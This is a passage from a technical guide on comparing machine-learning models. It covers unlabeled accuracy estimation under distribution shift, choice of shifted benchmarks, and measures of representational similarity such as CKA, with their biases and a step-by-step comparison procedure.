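ALine-S can't separate models that tie, because it gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same ordinary accuracy. The second method, ALine-D, also uses how much each network agrees with the others on the shifted inputs. For each pair, it estimates the average of their two shifted probits as

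probit(shifted agreement) + a × (average probit of their ordinary accuracies − probit(ordinary agreement)).

Three networks give three such equations with three unknown accuracies, so one can solve for each accuracy. With more networks, the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations. The table shows the average error of these estimates, in percentage points, and the average error under the simpler assumption that the error rate equals the disagreement rate.

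| Shifted data | ALine-D | Error assumed equal to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new test set) | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The agreement points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam were widely scattered (R² of 0.23 and 0.42), so a team could have seen in advance that the estimates would be unreliable. Estimates can also be wrong when the points lie close to a line. On CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.996, but the agreement line was steeper than the accuracy line, and the estimates were off by almost four percentage points. The match between the two lines has been observed in neural networks but not fully explained, and it didn't hold for other kinds of classifier.

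Checkpoints from a single training run can replace separately trained networks here, with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. Fitting this line only requires that the checkpoints' agreement on the two sets changes together, so they work even though they are too similar to be a good baseline for disagreement.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement-on-the-line and nine other methods for predicting performance on shifted data without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between predicted and true performance was above 0.7. Agreement-on-the-line met this threshold on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method.

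| Shifted data | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.991 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.859 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 0.508 |
| Photographs of faces, worst group (CelebA) | 0.162 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group (CheXpert) | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 |

On Camelyon17 and the chest X-rays, choosing the model with the highest predicted accuracy would have tended to select a bad one. Nearly all the methods did poorly on groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as blond men in a dataset where most blond people are women. Networks that share a shortcut can agree with one another and be confident even when they are wrong. The predictions worked much better when Yu and colleagues made groups from the ordinary categories of PACS, which involve no such shortcut.

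These correlations describe whole collections of models with different designs or starting weights. Even a correlation of 0.99 is little help in comparing two models that are half a point apart, and ALine-D's errors are larger than half a point on every dataset in the table above. Labelling the shifted inputs on which two close models disagree is a more useful way to choose between them.

### Choosing a shifted benchmark

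Artificial corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C, are easy to produce and control. They suit a team that expects blur or fog, but a good result on them doesn't necessarily carry over to a new hospital or continent. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can be robust to image corruptions but not to shifts between datasets, and that a method that helps on a standard image dataset can consistently hurt performance on satellite images.

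A large natural test set may contain only one example of the shift that matters. The shifted part of Camelyon17 has 85,054 images, but they all come from one hospital. The usual standard error estimates how much a model's score would vary across samples of images from that hospital, not across hospitals. Several small samples from different hospitals would be more informative for a model that will be used at many of them.

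Some new sources are also harder in themselves. Wheat heads, for example, are more difficult to count where the plants grow close together, whatever data the model was trained on. To measure the effect of the shift itself, Koh and colleagues compare a model trained on the usual data with one whose training data include some examples from the new source, and test both on the new source. For satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 32.3% without those examples and 48.6% with them. This comparison isn't needed to choose between two finished models, but it helps a team decide whether to collect local training data.

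The choice between an average and a worst-group score can matter more than the choice of dataset. In a WILDS task on toxic online comments, models trained the standard way had 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% on the worst demographic group. The standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for the average and 3.6 for the worst group, so the worst-group scores of two retrained models would typically differ by about four points. Giving the worst group extra weight in training raised its accuracy to 70.0%. Naming the important groups in advance and comparing models on each one is safest, because picking the lowest of many noisy scores exaggerates how poorly a model does.

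Group scores also depend on correct group labels. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared models after attempts to remove their reliance on a shortcut in Follicles, a medical dataset. Models with similar validation scores differed noticeably in group accuracy on the test set, although the model with the best validation score also did best on the test set. When an automatic method supplied the group labels, choosing a model by validation score worked about as well as choosing one at random.

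A team should also avoid tuning a model on the shifted test set it will use for the final comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method for shifted data is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. The paper reports that carefully tuned standard training did as well as the specialised methods of the time, and that selecting models on ordinary validation data gave better shifted accuracy than selecting them on separate shifted data. Koh and colleagues found that a separate shifted validation set worked at least as well on WILDS, possibly because WILDS has many more sources per dataset.

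For models trained on much of the public web, it is often unclear whether a benchmark is shifted from the training data. That data may include the test images, so the score may partly measure memorization. It may instead include many similar images, such as sketches. Training on these can improve accuracy on new sketches, but that improvement doesn't show that the model can handle an unfamiliar style. Effective robustness is also hard to interpret for such a model, because comparing it with the line assumes that all the models learned from the same known source.

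If the training data are open, one can search them for near-copies of the test images. Otherwise, the best check is a private set of examples collected after the model's training data were, using the same procedure as the public benchmark. If a model leads on the public set but not on the private one, its lead may come from having seen the public images.

Models trained on very large datasets still need testing on shifted data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on such datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Most of the evidence for a linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy comes from image classifiers, and the text models in the OODSelect study ranged only from BERT to GPT-2. A team comparing two current language models should therefore test both models on its own shifted data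 before relying on ordinary test accuracy.

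## Comparing internal representations

Two classifiers can give the same answer to every test input and still compute it differently. The difference may appear only when the inputs change. For example, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built two-channel images on which ordinary test accuracy couldn't show which channel a network relied on.

Differences in internal representations matter if other software uses a classifier's activations. A hospital might use an X-ray classifier's activations to find similar past scans, or train a small second classifier on them to spot badly exposed images. If a replacement classifier represents the scans differently, both tools can stop working even though the diagnoses stay the same.

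A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input. For n inputs and a layer with p neurons, these vectors form a table X with n rows and p columns. The measures below compare X with the corresponding table Y from another network, built from the same inputs in the same order.

### Why neurons don't match one to one

Comparing neuron 1 with neuron 1 makes no sense, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list other changes that have no effect on the output of a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero:

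- doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones
- duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero

A linear network has no nonlinear units, so its weights can change in even more ways without affecting its output. If it computes W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same output for any invertible matrix Q. A hidden neuron in the original network may then correspond to a weighted sum of all the hidden neurons in the new one. Most measures therefore compare how whole layers arrange the inputs, such as which inputs lie close together.

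### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). To calculate the linear version, first subtract each neuron's mean from its column. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each layer has a single neuron, this is the squared correlation between the two neurons.

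An equivalent calculation starts from the n × n tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries measure how similar each pair of inputs is in each layer. CKA treats each table as a long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the tables are proportional. The layers can have different widths, because both tables are n × n.

Rotating or reflecting a representation, which includes reordering its neurons, doesn't change linear CKA. Neither does multiplying all the activations by the same number, but stretching some directions more than others does.

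### Other measures

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** compares two layers by finding a weighted sum of neurons in each such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either layer doesn't change the result. A variant called PWCCA gives more weight to the sums that account for more of a layer's activity. When there are fewer inputs than neurons, CCA can find perfect correlations between unrelated layers.

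**Procrustes distance** measures the difference that remains between two representations after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. If the representations X and Y are centred and scaled to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the squared distance ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 2 minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY.

**Nearest-neighbour overlap** finds the k inputs closest to each input in each of the two layers and reports the average share that the two lists have in common. It ignores how far away the neighbours are.

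**Model stitching** connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer. The evaluator trains only this layer, then measures the combined network's accuracy.

The first three measures can give very different results from linear CKA for the same change. In the table, all neurons within a layer are uncorrelated, and there are enough inputs to ignore sampling error.

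| Change to a layer | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally active neurons, one then stretched tenfold | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Ten neurons, one with ten times the spread of the others; the nine weaker ones then deleted | 0.10 | 0.9996 | 0.08 |

CKA depends on squared variances, so the highest-variance directions dominate it, and it barely changes when nine of ten neurons are removed. CCA weights every direction equally, including those that may contain only noise.

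Stitching results are easier to interpret than CKA values because they are in units of accuracy, while CKA values have no intuitive meaning (*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, 2025). But a successful stitch shows only that the later layers can use what the early layers provide, so *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) describes stitching as a measure of compatibility, not similarity.

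### High CKA between unrelated layers

Ordinary CKA can be high for two unrelated layers. Suppose both contain p independent random values per input, each with variance 1. The n diagonal entries of XXᵀ compare each input with itself, so they are close to p. The other entries, roughly n² of them, vary around zero with variance p.

Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives about np², almost all of it from the diagonals. The squared length of each table is about np² + n²p. The expected CKA is therefore about

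np² / (np² + n²p) = p/(n + p).

| Width of both layers | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Neurons in a trained layer are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller. One can replace p in the formula with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the layer's principal components. This ratio equals p if all the variances are equal and is close to 1 if one component dominates. Two unrelated layers with 2,048 neurons each but a participation ratio of 50 have an expected CKA of only about 0.05 on 1,000 inputs.

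The bias affects real comparisons. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared two image classifiers with recordings of brain activity. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the recordings. Shuffling the recordings, so that each was paired with the wrong image, lowered CKA only slightly for one type of brain scan and not at all for the other.

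### Correcting for sampled inputs and sampled neurons

Debiased CKA removes the diagonals. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonal entries set to zero, r(i) and s(i) the sums of their i-th rows, and R and S the sums of all their entries. Then calculate

H(K, L) = [Σ K(i,j)L(i,j) − 2 Σ r(i)s(i)/(n − 2) + RS/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3)).

The last two terms in the square brackets do the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). For unrelated layers it is close to zero and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues used it on random and shuffled recordings and got scores of about zero for both.

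A different error arises when the evaluator records only some of the neurons, as is usual in brain research. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. If both full populations have participation ratio γ and the evaluator samples q neurons from each, the expected score is roughly the true CKA divided by

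1 + (γ − 1)/q.

With γ = 300 and q = 200, two perfectly aligned populations would score about 0.40 instead of 1. The error comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each sampled neuron with itself. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves those comparisons out. Researchers comparing two artificial networks can usually avoid the problem by recording every neuron in a layer, but it returns if they keep only a random subset to save memory.

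### A permutation baseline

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure:

1. Calculate the score s for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that its representations no longer belong to the same inputs, and calculate the score again. Repeat this about 200 times.
3. Pool the observed and shuffled scores, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
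4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. This assumes a measure with a maximum of 1.

A CKA of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.67 becomes 0.24.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. To correct for this, the evaluator has to shuffle the order of the inputs in the same way for all the layers of one model, rather than shuffling each pair separately, and record the highest score over all pairs. Repeating this with new shuffles gives a distribution of highest scores to use as the baseline.

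Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that representations become more alike as models become more capable, even between image and language models. They compared 204 pairs, each with one image model and one language model, on 1,024 captioned images. The widest models had eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models.

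| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement of inputs became much weaker, although the remaining correlations are positive. The claim that more capable models agree better on which inputs are neighbours still held. Chance has little effect on that measure, because two unrelated layers share on average only k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours among n inputs, or about 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. A version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. The language models came from the LLaMA, OpenLLaMA and BLOOM families, so the result may not hold for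 the latest models.

Scoring above a shuffled baseline is weak evidence that two models can be swapped, because any two competent X-ray classifiers will put similar scans near each other. A more relevant baseline is the similarity between two training runs of the same recipe.

### Do the measures react to the right changes?

A useful measure of representational similarity should be sensitive to changes that affect a network's behaviour and insensitive to those that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance meet these criteria.

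The first comparison used BERT language models pretrained with different seeds. The PWCCA distance between two models' seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model, so PWCCA was more sensitive to the seed than to large differences in depth. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers three steps away.

CKA did worst on the next test. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two models trained from different random seeds. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

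| Measure | Components deleted before it registers the change | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A high CKA can therefore hide the loss of most of the information that a later system needs.

Finally, they picked the most accurate model or layer in each collection and correlated the distance between its representation and each of the others' with the difference in accuracy.

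| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Word-overlap pairs in HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
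| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row uses the 100 copies of BERT that nearly tied on ordinary sentences but differed widely on HANS. Representations of ordinary sentences contained some information about which copies would fail. A team would still have needed the stress test, because Ding and colleagues used the HANS results to choose the reference model. In the last two rows, where the pretraining seed also varies, the measures were hardly informative.

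### Changing CKA without changing the output

Researchers can also change CKA scores on purpose. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues altered several layers until the CKA scores between them reached values chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour stayed almost the same. Murphy and colleagues trace part of this weakness to the fact that CKA can change greatly when the representations of a small subset of inputs shift together.

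CKA between two layers can be low even when the difference between them has no effect on the network's output. For example, suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated neurons, each with variance 1. If we add an eleventh neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, the network's output stays the same for every input. But if that neuron is unrelated to the others and has an activation of 100 for 1% of the inputs and zero for the rest, the CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.03.

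An extra neuron can raise CKA as well as lower it. If two unrelated layers of ten neurons each get the same extra neuron, their CKA rises from about zero to 0.999. Debiasing doesn't help in either case, because the extra neuron is a real part of the representation. One precaution is to recalculate CKA without the largest principal component of each layer. If the score changes greatly, a single direction largely determined it.

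### Results from the ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) applies a broader set of six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether the measures track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between networks trained with different seeds. Three check whether the measures can separate groups of networks deliberately trained in different ways, for example with random labels or with a shortcut in the data. The last checks whether neighbouring layers score as more similar than distant ones.

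*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports recent results and introduces new measures. One of these, AD-CKA, combines several layers. It converts each layer's matrix of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input, multiplies the chosen layers' matrices, and calculates CKA between the two networks' products. Inputs that are close in several layers therefore count more than inputs that are close in only one. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with differences in behaviour, where 1 would be ideal.

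| Measure | BERT, accuracy | SmolLM2, accuracy | BERT, predictions | SmolLM2, predictions | ResNet-18, accuracy | VGG-19, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

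No measure does well in every case. Each correlation comes from just ten networks, or 45 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.3 to differ significantly from zero, so most of the results for image networks could be noise.

AD-CKA looks promising for language models. It raised the correlation on Ding and colleagues' antonym test from 0.24, the best earlier result, to 0.41, and on the test with numbers from 0.12 to 0.20. However, combining layers spread across the network worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, while combining the deepest layers worked best for differences in predictions, so someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance which layers to combine.

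### Do identical outputs imply similar representations?

Braun and colleagues answer this exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. They assume that training has reached the lowest possible squared error and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. The results hold for any training data and any training method.

Without further conditions, the hidden layer can arrange the training inputs in almost any way. The researchers chose weights that made the hidden representations form the outline of an elephant while the output stayed correct. Gradually changing the weights from one equivalent solution to another also broke a linear decoder trained on the original activations, much as replacing a classifier could break the hospital's tool for finding badly exposed scans. A new linear connecting layer would make the decoder work again, so these networks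 would all count as fully compatible under stitching on the training inputs.

The arrangement becomes unique, apart from rotation, if the solution also has the smallest possible weights or the smallest combination of hidden activations and output weights. Braun and colleagues prove that tolerance of noise in the weights selects the second kind of solution. Neither tolerance of noise in the inputs nor good accuracy on other data makes the arrangement unique.

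Noise in the weights can affect two networks differently even if their outputs are identical without it. For example, a network with a single neuron that computes w₂w₁x gives the correct answer, 6x, whether its weights are 1 and 6 or both √6. But if each weight gets a small random error with variance σ², the expected squared error at x = 1 is about (w₁² + w₂²)σ², which is 37σ² for the first solution and 12σ² for the second. Such networks could therefore also respond differently to compression, which perturbs the weights too, although Braun and colleagues didn't test this.

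No complete theory covers networks with ReLU units, but the experiments agree. Braun and colleagues altered a digit classifier until its activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image. This proves that such networks exist but doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study the last layer of classifiers and language models, where the logit of each class or token is the dot product of the input's representation and a vector for that class or token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors vary in every available direction, then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's.

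Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have almost equal output probabilities, with a KL divergence as small as one likes, even though no linear map relates their representations. In their construction, the two models share a set of class vectors but assign them to different classes, and each input's representation moves with the vector of its class. Lengthening the vectors makes both models assign nearly all the probability to the same class for each input. The tiny probabilities of the other classes still differ, but they barely affect the KL divergence. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew, while the average canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001 or below.

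They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last hidden layer. Two of them had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, which is large, so the pair illustrates equal loss with different representations but not the theorem. A layer with hundreds of neurons also has far more room to keep related classes together.

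Nielsen and colleagues find a distance between models' outputs that guarantees similar representations when it is small enough. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities and gives unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last layers (where 1 means no similarity) is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of neurons. For this limit to be informative, ε has to be below 0.25 with two neurons and below about 0.00024 with 2,048. Their CIFAR-10 models weren't close enough for the limit to apply.

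*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion under stronger assumptions. If two networks have only as many neurons as a hard task requires, and a linear map relates them at each of two successive layers, then the individual neurons of the earlier layer must match, apart from their order and scale. They must match because each ReLU unit puts a kink in the output where its input crosses zero, and no invertible linear map can remove a kink. This result is consistent with Braun and colleagues' theorems, which concern linear networks. Those networks have no kinks, so the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the neurons. Modern networks have kinks, but they usually also have far more neurons than their task requires, so an evaluator can't assume that their neurons match.

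### A procedure for comparing two models

1. **Decide what will use the activations.** If nothing reads them and nobody plans to train the model further, compare the outputs and skip the remaining steps.
2. **Choose the layer before seeing any scores.** Use the layer that the other software reads. For a general comparison, take the last hidden layer and a few evenly spaced earlier ones. If you search for the best-matching pair, include the search in the permutation baseline.
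3. **Choose the inputs.** They should come from the intended use, with important groups analysed separately. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that the similarity of two models can vary considerably from one dataset to another. It also found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA for a collection as large as ImageNet.
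4. **Choose a measure that ignores only what the application can tolerate.** Nearest-neighbour overlap suits a tool that retrieves similar scans. If you will train a new linear classifier on the activations, a rotation or stretch does little harm, so test how well such a classifier works. An existing classifier tolerates no change at all, so run it on the new activations directly. For a general comparison, report debiased CKA together with Procrustes distance, which is more sensitive to the weaker directions.
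5. **Calculate two baselines.** Shuffled inputs give the score for unrelated layers, and repeated training runs give the score for ordinary retraining. A debiased CKA of 0.80 between the old and new models would be unremarkable if reruns of the old model score between 0.75 and 0.85, but not if they score between 0.93 and 0.96.
6. **Measure behaviour on the same inputs.** Report the disagreement rate next to the similarity score, and run the stress tests that matter for the application. If you plan further training, give both models the same short period of it and compare the results. When the similarity score and the behaviour point in different directions, base the decision on the behaviour.
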